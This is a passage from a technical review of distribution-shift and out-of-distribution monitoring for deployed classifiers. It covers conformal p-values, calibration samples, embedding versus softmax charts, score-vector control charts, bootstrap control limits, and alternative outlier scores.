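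More training data should narrow the difference. When Hui and colleagues increased the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, the spread of the test embeddings fell and that of the training embeddings rose. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) gives a theoretical bound on the gap between the within-class variance of the training data and that of the whole population. For a class with n training examples, the bound is proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many examples.

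Monitoring an earlier hidden layer might also help. In a small experiment with 1,000 handwritten digits, Hui and colleagues found that the last hidden layer collapsed first and most, and the first hidden layer least. They call this result preliminary and did not test whether monitoring earlier layers works better.

For the image charts, this explanation is likely but not proven. Malinovskaya and colleagues plotted the embeddings and found a region with many test images and no reference images, and they suggest that the test data are more dispersed. But the plot used the 2,000 highest-scoring images per class, so selection alone could explain why the region had no reference images. They did not test the explanation directly by comparing charts that use training images as the reference sample with charts that use held-out images.

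### One reference sample for all classes

Malinovskaya and colleagues also tried merging the classes into a single reference sample. The resulting chart does not use the predicted class, so a misclassified cat image is no longer compared only with images of the wrong class. With 30,000 merged images, the alarm rate on ordinary images fell to 8–10% for the projection depths.

The charts then detected only 1–2% of the foreign images, except with Mahalanobis depth, which detected 19% but also raised alarms on 15% of ordinary images, and robust halfspace depth, which detected 24% but raised alarms on 20%. On the questions, no depth raised alarms more often on foreign inputs than on ordinary ones, apart from differences of one or two percentage points that could easily be chance. The charts worked well only on the sonar signals, where every depth except simplicial depth detected all the foreign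 signals and raised alarms on at most 8% of ordinary ones.

Malinovskaya and colleagues attribute the poor detection to the much lower depths of the reference points in a merged sample, but low depths alone can't explain it because the chart uses only the order of the depths. A more likely reason is that a merged sample consists of ten separate clumps, and a foreign image in the gaps between them can get a high depth. This fits the results for projection depth, with which the chart signalled less often on foreign images than on ordinary ones.

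### Held-out calibration data and conformal p-values

A better remedy is to keep the classes separate and set the limit with labelled examples that the network has never been trained on. Statisticians call this a calibration sample. Suppose that the analyst has n calibration embeddings c₁, …, c_n for a class and a depth function D that is already fixed. For a new embedding z, the conformal p-value is

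p(z) = (1 + #{i : D(c_i) ≤ D(z)}) / (n + 1).

The chart raises an alarm if p ≤ α. The p-value is calculated like the rank r, but with calibration embeddings instead of training embeddings, and with one added to both the numerator and the denominator. If 150 of 3,000 calibration embeddings are no deeper than the new one, r computed from them is 150/3,000, or 0.05, and p is 151/3,001, or 0.0503.

The guarantee behind this p-value needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, only that the calibration inputs and the new ordinary input are exchangeable. This means that putting them in a different order would not change their joint distribution, which is the case if they are independent draws from the same source. As in the calculation for the r chart, the new input is then equally likely to take any place in the order of depth. Without ties, p therefore takes each of the values 1/(n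 + 1), 2/(n + 1), …, 1 with equal probability, and

P(p ≤ α) = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋ / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 100 calibration inputs and α = 0.05, the false-alarm rate is 5/101, or 4.95%, compared with 5.9% for the r chart without the correction. Ties can lower the corrected rate but not raise it. The added one counts the new input itself, and *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) notes that it also keeps the p-value from being zero. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a chart with α = 0.05 needs at least 19 calibration inputs per class to raise any alarm.

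Training embeddings fail the exchangeability condition because the network's weights depend on them but not on the new input. *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection* (Haroush, Frostig and colleagues, 2021) makes this point about detectors in general and explains that the dependence makes new observations look unusual. The chart can still measure depth within the cloud of training embeddings, as long as the depths it ranks the new input against come from held-out data. This reduces the number of labelled examples needed, because estimating the shape of a cloud in 16 dimensions takes more of them than setting a limit.

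*Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (Burger, 2025) proposes the same kind of chart for factories. The chart plots conformal p-values over time with a single limit at α. Burger describes exchangeability as a formal version of a process being in control. Liu's r chart from 1995 is almost the same chart when the reference data are held out, although Burger presents the link between control charts and conformal prediction as new.

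Calibration corrects the limit but doesn't improve the order in which a depth ranks the images. The trade-off curve from the image experiment therefore roughly shows what a properly calibrated chart would detect. At its lowest point, the chart signals on 18% of ordinary images and detects about 59% of foreign ones. If the curve keeps bending in the same direction below that point, a chart that signals on 5% of ordinary images would detect between roughly 16% and 40% of foreign ones. A smooth curve fitted to the four points gives about 23%. These estimates are extrapolated from a single network, but they are far below the 79% in the main results.

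### Calibration when the classifier makes mistakes

A p-value for the true class would be valid for every ordinary input, but the chart knows only the predicted class. Haroush and colleagues bound the resulting false-alarm rate by

α · P(correct) + P(misclassified).

For the image classifier and α = 0.05, this is 0.05 × 0.904 + 0.096, or about 14%. Their proof assumes that correctly classified inputs have p-values at or below α no more often than their class as a whole. This is plausible, and calibrating only on correctly classified inputs guarantees it, because new correctly classified inputs are then exchangeable with the calibration sample.

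An analyst who wants a total false-alarm rate of 5% can calibrate on all held-out inputs with the same predicted class, whether or not the prediction is right. New ordinary inputs with that prediction are exchangeable with this sample, so the guarantee also covers misclassified inputs. This calibration doesn't require labels, provided that the held-out inputs are known to be ordinary. However, it weakens detection. If nearly 10% of the calibration inputs are misclassified and most of them are outlying, they take up most of the lowest 5% of ranks, and a foreign input has to be at least as unusual as they are to set off an alarm.

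Haroush and colleagues instead compute a p-value for every class and use the largest, so the chart signals only if the input is unusual for all the classes. For an ordinary input, the p-value for its true class is valid, and the largest p-value can't be smaller, so the false-alarm rate is at most α however often the classifier is wrong. Unlike a merged reference sample, this method leaves the gaps between the classes outside every cloud. But the chart misses a foreign input if it looks typical of any class, and the monitor has to compute ten depths per image instead of one.

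Their own detector, MaSF, takes the largest value in each channel of every layer instead of using depth. It compares these values with those from the training images of the predicted class, then combines the evidence within layers and then across them. A final comparison with held-out images turns the result into a p-value. To check the guarantee, they used 800 held-out images per class for calibration and another 200 for testing, on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The p-values of the test images were close to uniform, as they should be.

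Anyone who runs a calibrated chart can do the same check on normal inputs not used in the calibration. About 5% of these inputs should have p-values at or below 0.05, about 10% at or below 0.10, and so on.

*p-DkNN* (Dziedzic, Rabanser and colleagues, 2022) also compares hidden-layer values with held-out data. It measures the distances from a new input to its nearest neighbours in each layer and tests whether one class is closer than the others. A small p-value is evidence that the input belongs to a class, rather than evidence that it is abnormal, and the method declines to classify the input if no p-value is small enough. These p-values come from t-tests on the distances, so the rank argument above does not guarantee that they are valid.

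### One calibration sample for many inputs

Like the false-alarm rates of the r chart, the conformal guarantee is an average over possible calibration samples. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, stress that this may not reassure someone who has only one sample. If the depths have no ties, the false-alarm rate of a chart with a given calibration sample follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋. With 800 calibration inputs and α = 0.05, about one sample in ten gives a rate above 6%, so with ten classes, at least one will often have a rate that high. Burger's statement that the p-value chart controls the long-run false-alarm rate at α is therefore true only on average over calibration samples.

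A stricter limit solves this. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) searches for the limit that keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α with a chosen probability. With 1,000 calibration inputs, α = 0.05 and a probability of 90%, the limit is about 0.041. Bates and colleagues instead adjust the p-values so that the guarantee holds for every α at once. This adjustment is stricter. In their example with 1,000 calibration inputs, it raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038.

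Sharing a calibration sample also makes the p-values of different inputs correlated, just as sharing a reference sample does for the ranks on the S chart. The correlation between any two p-values is only 1/(n + 2), but it can raise the false alarm rate of a test that combines many of them. Bates and colleagues show this for Fisher's test, a standard test that combines p-values to check whether a batch contains any outliers. When the batch is three times as large as the calibration sample, a test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 20.5%.

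The correlation between conformal p-values does less harm if the aim is to limit the share of false alarms among all alarms, as in the calculation at the start of this section. The expected value of that share is the false discovery rate. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps this rate at or below a chosen limit q. It sorts the p-values of m inputs from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m, and flags the inputs with the k smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that this works with conformal p-values despite the correlation, again on average over calibration samples.

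The procedure won't make a weak detector strong. Suppose a service checks 10,000 images a day, 100 of them foreign, and accepts q = 10%. With 1,000 calibration images per class, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, and the procedure can flag images at that value only if at least 100 images have it. About ten ordinary images will, so about 90 of the 100 foreign images would have to be more outlying than every calibration image. Otherwise the procedure will often flag nothing. A larger calibration sample allows smaller p-values, but the foreign images would still have to lie well outside their predicted classes.

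Two papers extend these guarantees. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) bounds the share of alarms that are false at all limits simultaneously, so an analyst can choose the limit after looking at the results. *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2026) weights inputs differently when testing many of them.

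### When ordinary inputs are not exchangeable

The guarantee fails if the calibration data influence the chart in any other way. Using them to choose the layer, the depth or the number of training passes makes them less like new data. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) updates its thresholds while training an image detector, then calibrates again once the model is fixed, because the p-values have a guarantee only then. Calibrating only on the images with the highest softmax scores would also invalidate the guarantee, for the same reason that this selection distorted the original charts.

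Dependent inputs are a harder problem. A calibration sample of 3,000 frames from three videos contains much less information than 3,000 separate photographs. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) addresses this problem in robotics, where each step depends on all the earlier ones. It treats a whole sequence of steps as one calibration example, because the sequences can be exchangeable even if the steps within them are not. For a video classifier, this would mean calibrating on many separate videos and accepting a guarantee per video rather than per frame.

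Calibration data collected after deployment may be contaminated with foreign inputs. According to *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025), this usually causes too few alarms. If 5% of the calibration inputs are foreign and lie outside the class, they take up the lowest 5% of ranks. At α = 0.01, another foreign input of the same kind would then set off an alarm only about one time in five. False alarms can also become more common if the foreign inputs look more typical than the ordinary ones, but 5% contamination could raise the rate only from 5% to about 5.3%. Malinovskaya and colleagues leave open when to update a reference sample with recent data. The main risk of updating is a gradual loss of sensitivity.

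Finally, a false alarm rate that is right for a class as a whole can be wrong for part of it. Suppose 10% of the photographs of dogs are taken at night and their embeddings lie near the edge of the class. The chart could signal on 40% of the night photographs and 1% of the others, and the overall rate would be about 5%. If night photographs become more common in winter, alarms will too, even though the photographs are of a familiar kind. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) develops localized p-values for inputs that are unusual only in their particular context, and proves that they remain valid with a finite calibration sample. For a chart on embeddings, a simpler precaution is to record conditions such as the time of day and check the alarm rate separately for each.

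## Watching inputs, embeddings, outputs or labels

The changes a monitor can detect depend first of all on where it measures. A calibrated chart can have exactly the intended false-alarm rate and still miss a change that doesn't affect the values it plots.

When a network's weights are fixed, the input determines the embedding, and the embedding determines the softmax scores. Each step can remove part of a change in the input distribution, but neither can add to it. A change in P(Y | X) alone, as in the newsletter example, appears only in the labels.

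The table lists the changes that each kind of monitor could detect given plenty of data. The embedding entries apply to a monitor that ranks each embedding within its predicted class, as the r chart does.

| Change | Raw inputs | Embeddings | Softmax scores | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs change in a way that doesn't affect the embedding or the correct answer | Yes | No | No | No |
| A foreign input gets a typical embedding of a known class | Yes | No | No | Yes, if "none of these" is an allowed label |
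| A foreign input gets an unusual embedding but a high softmax score | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, on the same condition |
| Labels change their meaning, inputs stay the same | No | No | No | Yes |
| Some classes become more common, each class looks the same | Yes | Hardly | Yes | Yes |

### A hard case for each place

A change in a network's inputs can fail to reach its later layers. A neuron that computes x₁ + x₂ gives 5 for both (2, 3) and (4, 1), so if later layers depend on x₁ and x₂ only through that sum, they respond identically to both inputs. Such a change is often harmless, and a monitor on the raw inputs then raises an unnecessary alarm. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) reports a harmless change in the MNIST handwritten digits, where the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right compared with those in the test set. A test on the raw pixels gave a p-value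 of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the paper's check for damage to the classifier classed the difference as harmless.

The same loss of information is a hard problem for embedding charts when the two inputs need different answers. If the network gives a rabbit the embedding of a typical cat, the rabbit also gets the softmax scores of a typical cat, so charting the output instead can't help.

A chart on the network's outputs can miss a wrong answer given with high confidence. Suppose the embedding has two values, e₁ and e₂, which the network uses directly as the raw values for cat and dog. The softmax score for cat then depends only on the difference e₁ − e₂. Cats cluster around (4, 0) with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, and a typical cat scores 0.98. A teapot at (12, 8) gets the same score because the difference is the same, although its T² is 128. A teapot at (12, 0) scores even higher,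 at 0.999994. A chart on the embeddings would raise an alarm for both teapots.

Larger networks lose information in the same way. The ten softmax scores of a CIFAR-10 classifier add up to 1, so only nine can vary freely. If the output layer comes directly after an embedding of 16 values, the embedding can move in at least seven independent directions without changing any of the scores.

Monitoring with labels is hard when the labels arrive too late to be useful, or when a change does not affect the classifier's error rate. Score vectors, described below, can detect some changes of the second kind.

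The r chart can easily miss a change in how common the classes are. If dogs become more common but look the same as before, the ranks within the predicted class "dog" stay nearly uniform. They can shift a little because the share of misclassified inputs in each predicted class changes. Softmax scores reflect the change directly, as *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) points out. An operator who uses an r chart can also count the predicted classes, which takes almost no extra computation.

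A higher proportion of dogs can also change P(Y | X). If cats and dogs are equally common, a blurred photograph might be equally likely to show either. Once dogs are nine times as common as cats, the same photograph has a 90% probability of showing a dog. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) uses labels to test separately for changes in the inputs, the labels and the relation between them. In one experiment that changed only the class proportions, the tests detected changes in P(X), P(Y) and P(Y | X) for many sizes of shift. They correctly found no change in P(X | Y), because the inputs within each class had the same distribution as before.

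### The argument against raw inputs

Malinovskaya and colleagues did not test monitoring on raw inputs, even though raw inputs may contain the most information. They excluded them beforehand, arguing that typical inputs to neural networks are too complex and have too many features.

The argument has a sound statistical basis. A T² chart of CIFAR-10 images needs a 3,072 × 3,072 covariance matrix, with about 4.7 million distinct entries. With 3,000 reference images per class, the estimated matrix has no inverse, so T² can't be computed. With 4,000, the inverse exists but is very unreliable.

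Even when the covariance matrix is known exactly, extra dimensions dilute a shift and make it harder to detect. Suppose the values are normally distributed and an input moves by five standard deviations in one direction. This adds 25 to the average T², whatever the number of dimensions. In 16 dimensions, in-control values of T² average 16 with a standard deviation of 5.7, and a chart with α = 0.05 detects about 92% of such inputs. In 3,072 dimensions, the standard deviation is 78, and the chart detects only about 9%, because the random variation in thousands of irrelevant directions hides the shift.

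This comparison favours embeddings because it assumes that the network passes on the whole change. It also underrates raw images, whose neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. According to Rabanser and colleagues, 32 directions account for roughly 80% of the variation in CIFAR-10. A monitor could also look at batches instead of single images, which makes a small but consistent change much easier to detect. Experiments are therefore needed to show how badly raw inputs do in practice.

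### Raw pixels and softmax scores compared

Rabanser and colleagues measured this for batches. They changed sets of images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 by adding noise, rotating or shifting the pictures, removing some of the images of one class, or altering pixels deliberately to mislead the classifier. They then tested whether a batch from a changed set differed from ordinary images at α = 0.05. Each test compared the two samples one value at a time, with a stricter limit to allow for the number of values.

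These are the shares of changes that the tests detected, averaged over both datasets:

| Values tested | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| 32 principal components | 11% | 36% | 54% | 63% |
| Autoencoder, untrained | 12% | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Autoencoder, trained | 18% | 38% | 55% | 69% |
| Softmax scores | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
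| Predicted class only | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |

Principal components are the directions in which the images vary most. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input, here to 32 values, and learns to reconstruct the input from those values. An untrained autoencoder compresses with random weights.

The results support only part of the argument from dimension. With ten images, every compressed version except the bare class prediction did better than raw pixels. With 100 or 1,000 images, principal components and autoencoders did about as well as raw pixels, although they had 32 values instead of hundreds or thousands. Softmax scores did clearly better, so the values' relevance to the classes seems to matter more than their number.

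The advantage of softmax scores depends on testing each score separately. With 1,000 images, a kernel test, which compares all the values jointly, detected only 50% of the changes from softmax scores, compared with 55% from raw pixels and 61% from the untrained autoencoder.

Tests on softmax scores also missed changes that barely affected the classifier's output. Even with 10,000 images, the one-at-a-time tests detected 10% of the changes with the weakest noise, compared with 100% with the strongest. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that inputs can change while their compressed values do not, but they expect this to be very rare unless somebody causes it deliberately.

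*Failing Loudly* did not test the classifier's own hidden layers, so its results can't show whether embeddings are better than outputs. It also compared whole batches, whereas an r chart checks each input separately.

### The classifier's own embeddings and those of other networks

*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* compared five encoders, networks that turn an image into an embedding. One came from the medical classifier itself, so its embeddings were the classifier's own hidden values. Another had learned to classify everyday photographs, and a third had random weights. The other two were self-supervised, having learned from unlabeled images, one from photographs and the other from the same type of medical image as the test data.

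The classifier's own encoder did relatively poorly at detecting a change in the gender mix of chest X-ray patients, especially when the change was mild or the test set small. Self-supervised encoders detected such subtle changes better, probably because training a network to recognise diseases does little to preserve differences between men and women in its embeddings. Networks can therefore filter out part of an input change in real data as well as in artificial cases.

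The operator could therefore monitor the embeddings of a second network. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) does this for driving images, comparing features from foundation models (large networks trained on broad collections of data) with features from standard networks and autoencoders. A second network can detect changes that the classifier filters out, but it will also detect harmless ones. It can't detect when the classifier has given an ordinary-looking input an unusual embedding.

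In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026), switching from one collection of aerial images to another made all three types of classifier less accurate. Monitors that used ResNet-18 features generally detected the switch more often as the number of images per test increased.

*Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* (2026) monitors the embeddings of networks that recognise artificial voices. It counts the inputs that set off an alert, and divides the rest into those the network classified correctly and those it got wrong. Errors without an alert are hard to detect from embeddings because the inputs look familiar. Alert rates were often high on recordings from outside the original benchmark, as intended. But according to the paper, new recordings from the same benchmark may not have the same distribution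 as the training reference, so it is hard to tell which alerts are false.

The doctoral thesis *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) argues that tests on inputs or outputs give limited information about changes in a model's behaviour. It proposes monitoring feature attributions, which estimate how much each input variable contributed to a prediction. In a linear model, for example, a variable's contribution is its weight times its distance from the average. If applicants' incomes and debts both rise, the changes in their contributions to the credit score can cancel out, so the distribution of scores stays the same while the distributions of the attributions change. A variable with zero weight has zero attribution, so a change in it causes no alarm.

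### Softmax scores and embeddings on CIFAR-10

Malinovskaya and colleagues compared embeddings and outputs on their image task, using r charts with the same reference images. For the softmax output, they tried Mahalanobis distance and the Natural Outlier Factor, which compares each point with its neighbours and has no settings to choose. The table shows these results alongside those for Mahalanobis depth on embeddings. The first figure in each pair is the signal rate on ordinary images, and the second is the detection rate on foreign ones.

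| Values and measure | 2,000 reference images | 3,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, Mahalanobis distance | 57% / 92% | 44% / 87% | 33% / 79% |
| Softmax, Natural Outlier Factor | 60% / 92% | 47% / 86% | 36% / 78% |
| Embedding, Mahalanobis depth | 51% / 92% | 43% / 88% | 34% / 79% |
| Embedding, projection depth (better version) | 47% / 91% | 39% / 86% | 31% / 79% |

With 4,000 reference images, projection depth on embeddings and Mahalanobis distance on softmax output detected the same share of foreign images, but the embedding chart's false-alarm rate on ordinary images was two percentage points lower. If 1% of incoming images were foreign, they would cause 2.5% of the embedding chart's alarms and 2.4% of the softmax chart's, a difference no operator would notice.

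The embedding chart had a clearer advantage with 2,000 reference images. Its alarm rate on ordinary images was ten points lower, while its detection rate was one point lower. The 2,000 highest softmax scores in a class are probably all so close to 1 that their differences carry little information.

Projection depth has a slight advantage in this comparison because the paper uses the better version for each sample size, the symmetric one for 2,000 and 3,000 images and the asymmetric one for 4,000. An operator would have to choose a version before seeing the results. Mahalanobis depth and Mahalanobis distance put points in the same order, so comparing the first and third rows of the table isolates the effect of monitoring embeddings rather than softmax output. With 2,000 reference images, embeddings gave six points fewer alarms on ordinary images at the same detection rate. With 4,000, softmax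 output was one point better.

The comparison may have put the softmax charts at a disadvantage, however. The paper describes their data as one-dimensional, although the classifier has ten softmax scores. Presumably the charts used only the highest score, which discards any information in the other nine. The reference images were also chosen for having the highest softmax scores, so the selection affected the softmax charts most directly. The appendix on random reference samples covers only depth computed on embeddings.

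The paper is right that the output does not always contain enough information for monitoring, as the teapot example shows, but its results are weak evidence for this. In the simulated test, the Natural Outlier Factor on softmax output and the recommended depth on embeddings both raised alarms on 4% of normal points and all foreign points. An operator who already logs softmax scores should test a chart of those first, and adopt an embedding chart only if it does better.

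### Charts of the score vector

When labels are available, the obvious chart is one of the error rate. Zhang, Bui and Apley (2020), in *Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors*, propose a more sensitive one. Let θ be the model's parameters and P(y | x; θ) the probability that it gives to label y for input x. The score vector is

s(θ; x, y) = ∇ log P(y | x; θ),

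where ∇ stands for the derivatives with respect to all the parameters. It gives the direction in which θ would have to move to make the observed label more probable.

If the labels really follow the model's probabilities, these directions cancel out on average. Since ∇ log P = ∇P / P, the expected score for a given x is

Σ_y P(y | x; θ) · ∇ log P(y | x; θ) = Σ_y ∇P(y | x; θ) = ∇ Σ_y P(y | x; θ) = ∇1 = 0.

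The last step holds because the probabilities of all the labels add up to 1, whatever θ is. If P(Y | X) changes so that the best parameters move by a small amount Δθ, the mean score becomes approximately I·Δθ, where I is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the data determine each parameter. If the data determine all the parameters, the mean score can't stay at zero.

A spam filter might give the weekly newsletter a 20% probability of being spam. The score for the model's constant term is then y − 0.2, where y is 1 if a reader considers the newsletter spam and 0 otherwise. While 20% of readers consider it spam, the mean score is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.2) = 0. When the share rises to 50%, the mean becomes 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.3.

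The score can also detect changes that don't affect the error rate. Suppose a bank has two groups of customers of equal size, A and B, and 30% of each group default. The model gives everyone a 30% risk, so the bank predicts "no default" for everyone and is wrong 30% of the time. Then the default rate falls to 0% in group A and rises to 60% in group B. The bank is still wrong 30% of the time, so a chart of the error rate doesn't show the change. But a refitted model would predict default for group B and be wrong only 20% of the time.

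If the model has a weight for each group, the score for that weight is y − 0.3 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. The mean score moves from 0 to 0.5 × (0 − 0.3) = −0.15 for group A and to 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.15 for group B. A chart of these two means would detect the change.

Zhang, Bui and Apley smooth the score vectors with an exponentially weighted moving average, like the one Messaoud used for ranks, giving the newest vector weight λ. They then plot Hotelling's T² for the smoothed vectors. They fit the model to one part of the stable data and set the control limit from the other. They also estimate the covariance matrix from the first part, because estimating it from the same data as the limit would make the limit too low.

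Their main example covers 196,587 credit card customers between 2003 and 2008, of whom 1.8% defaulted within nine months of opening an account. They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on data up to 2005, set the limits with data from 2006, and monitored from January 2007 to August 2008, as the subprime mortgage crisis developed. The score chart for the logistic regression signalled consistently. In their simulations, score charts did better than existing methods in every example, often by a large margin.

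The example also shows the drawback of waiting for labels. A customer who doesn't default gets a label only after nine months, so nearly all the information on the chart is nine months old. A chart of the inputs or embeddings can signal on the day somebody applies, but it can't detect that the same kind of applicant has become riskier.

A score chart can raise an alarm when only the inputs have changed. Zhang, Bui and Apley note that such a change can increase the spread of the scores, and therefore T², even if their mean stays at zero. They recommend an additional chart for each parameter, which is less sensitive to this problem and can show which part of the model no longer fits. If the model is only approximately right, the mean can also move. For example, a straight line fitted to a curved relation has errors that cancel over the training data, but not over new inputs that all come from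 one end of the curve.

In a neural network with a softmax output, the score for the last-layer weight that links hidden neuron j to class c is

(1[y = c] − s_c) · h_j,

where 1[y = c] is 1 if the label is c and 0 otherwise, s_c is the softmax score and h_j the neuron's value after the activation function. The chart thus combines the prediction error with the last hidden layer. If that layer has discarded the difference between groups A and B, as it well might when both have the same risk in training, a chart of the last layer's scores will miss the change at the bank.

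### Control limits from the bootstrap

The older method, which sets the control limit from held-out data, works badly for small false-alarm rates. Wu and Apley demonstrate this in *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts* with a linear model and 2,000 training examples. With half of the data held out and a target false-alarm rate of α = 0.001, the limit is essentially the largest of 1,000 values of T². These values come from a moving average over roughly 100 observations, so they amount to only about ten separate readings. The actual false-alarm rate exceeded 0.06. According to Wu and Apley, the older method generally needs at least 10,000 held-out examples for a rate of 0.001.

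They use the bootstrap instead, which imitates new samples by drawing repeatedly from the data at hand. It takes three steps:

1. Draw n examples at random from the n training examples, allowing repeats, and refit the model to them. About 36.8% of the original examples don't appear in the draw.
2. Treat those left-out examples as future data. Draw many streams of score vectors from them and compute T² along each stream.
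3. Repeat the whole procedure with new draws and pool the results. The limit for the i-th new observation is the value that a share α of the pooled T² values at step i exceed.

In the linear example, 100 refitted models with 200 streams each give 20,000 values for every step. The final model can use all the training data because setting the limit doesn't require a separate sample.

The left-out examples stand in for future data, but there are few of them, so their average is off by chance and the simulated streams vary too much. Wu and Apley derive a correction. Their formula implies that without it, the limit would be about 25% too high with 2,000 training examples and λ = 0.01, so the chart would detect real changes later. With the correction, the false-alarm rate stayed close to 0.001. In a typical run, the chart detected a change in the linear relation after 58 observations.

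The procedure controls the false-alarm rate at each step, not the average run length, and it doesn't apply to models without a differentiable likelihood, such as random forests. It also requires refitting the model about 100 times, which is feasible for the network in the second example, with its few thousand parameters, but not for a large one. In that example, the chart monitors only the 33 parameters in the network's last layer.

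### Monitoring calibration

*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026; first posted in October 2025) describes a method that needs only the predicted probabilities and the outcome labels, without access to the model's internals. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed rates. For example, about 70% of the images given a 70% probability of showing a vehicle should show one.

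Their example is a network that sorts CIFAR-10 images into vehicles and animals. Its raw scores were far too extreme, so Franck and colleagues first corrected each score x with the function

g(x; δ, γ) = δx^γ / (δx^γ + (1 − x)^γ).

The parameter δ shifts the odds and γ stretches or compresses them. With the values fitted to the test images (δ = 0.89 and γ = 0.17), a raw score of 0.99 becomes a probability of 0.66, which is another reason not to read softmax scores as probabilities.

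The chart then compares two explanations for each new label, that the corrected probability p is right or that it is off in a particular way. It adds up the evidence as

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + W_t),

where W_t is the logarithm of the label's probability under the second explanation divided by its probability under the first. Suppose the second explanation is that the predictions are too extreme, with γ = 1/2. A prediction of 0.9 should then have been 0.75. If the image shows a vehicle, W is ln(0.75/0.9) = −0.18, and if it shows an animal, W is ln(0.25/0.1) = 0.92. As long as 90% of such images show vehicles, W averages −0.07 and S stays near zero. If the share drops to 75%, W averages 0.09 and S climbs.

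To test the chart, Franck and colleagues trained a network on images without birds or aeroplanes. The chart gave no signal during the first 3,500 test images, which contained neither. From image 3,501 on, half of the images showed birds or aeroplanes, and the chart signalled at image 3,533, after about 16 images of the new kinds. When the training data included birds and aeroplanes, the chart gave no signal in 7,500 images.

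Detection was quick, but every image came with a label, and half of the images suddenly belonged to the new kinds. Franck and colleagues expect detection to take longer if new kinds appear only occasionally. The result also depended on which type of error each chart was designed to detect. Charts for predictions that are too extreme, or too low, detected the change, while charts for the opposite errors missed it, so an analyst who doesn't know what to expect needs several charts.

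The new images had correct labels, because a bird is still an animal and an aeroplane is still a vehicle. A rabbit sent to a classifier of cats and dogs has no correct label, so a calibration chart can use it only if the labeller's answer "neither" counts as an error. A calibration chart would also miss the change at the bank, because 30% of the customers with a predicted risk of 30% still default. Franck and colleagues consider score vectors less practical for networks with thousands of parameters, and their own chart works even when the operator has no access to the model's weights.

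### Choosing which inputs to label

An operator who can't label every input can use a monitor that needs no labels to choose which ones to label. Rabanser and colleagues train a second classifier to tell new inputs from old ones, label the inputs it most confidently classifies as new, and check the original classifier's accuracy on them. In their experiments, this approximated the accuracy on the new data well, with 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than the full sample would need.

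The method correctly identified a harmless change in COIL-100, a set of photographs of 100 objects on a turntable. The old data showed each object from angles between 0° and 175°, and the new data showed the other side. The tests detected the difference, but the classifier remained accurate. An embedding chart could select inputs for labelling in the same way, by choosing those with the lowest ranks. It would never select a foreign input at the centre of a class, so some of the labels should go to inputs chosen at random.

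## Other ways to score the same embeddings

The r chart uses depth only to rank embeddings, so any other measure of how unusual an embedding is can replace it. Finding out what depth adds requires comparing it with other scores on the same embeddings.

The Mahalanobis distance, a popular alternative, ranks points exactly as Mahalanobis depth does, because both depend only on T². An r chart therefore raises the same alarms with either score, as long as both use the same mean and covariance matrix. Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022) note in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* that a simple rescaling turns the distance into a depth. (OOD means "out-of-distribution", the usual computer science term for foreign inputs.) A paper that reports an advantage of depth over Mahalanobis distance has therefore compared one depth with another.

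### How the alternatives score a point

The simplest alternative is the distance from the new embedding to its k-th nearest neighbour in the reference sample. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that first divides every embedding by its length, so only its direction counts. In the earlier example, cats cluster around (4, 0). A teapot at (12, 0) has a T² of 64, but it lies in the same direction as a typical cat, so this version can't detect it.

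The local outlier factor also takes into account how crowded the neighbourhood is. It estimates the density at a point as 1 divided by the average distance to the k nearest neighbours, and then divides the neighbours' average density by the point's own. If reference points in one region are typically 1 apart and a new point lies 5 away from them, its factor is about 5. In a sparse region where the reference points are themselves 5 apart, the same distance gives a factor of about 1, which is normal. (The full definition also puts a lower bound on each distance, which makes the factor more stable in crowded regions.)

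A kernel density score places a smooth bump, such as a bell curve, on every reference point and adds up their heights at the new point. The version that Malinovskaya and colleagues tested then compares this density with the densities around the neighbouring points.

An isolation forest picks a coordinate at random, cuts the data at a random value between the smallest and the largest, and keeps cutting until the point being scored is alone. It repeats this many times and counts the cuts, and unusual points need fewer of them. Among the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 100, the first cut has a 97% chance of falling between 3 and 100, which isolates the 100 immediately.

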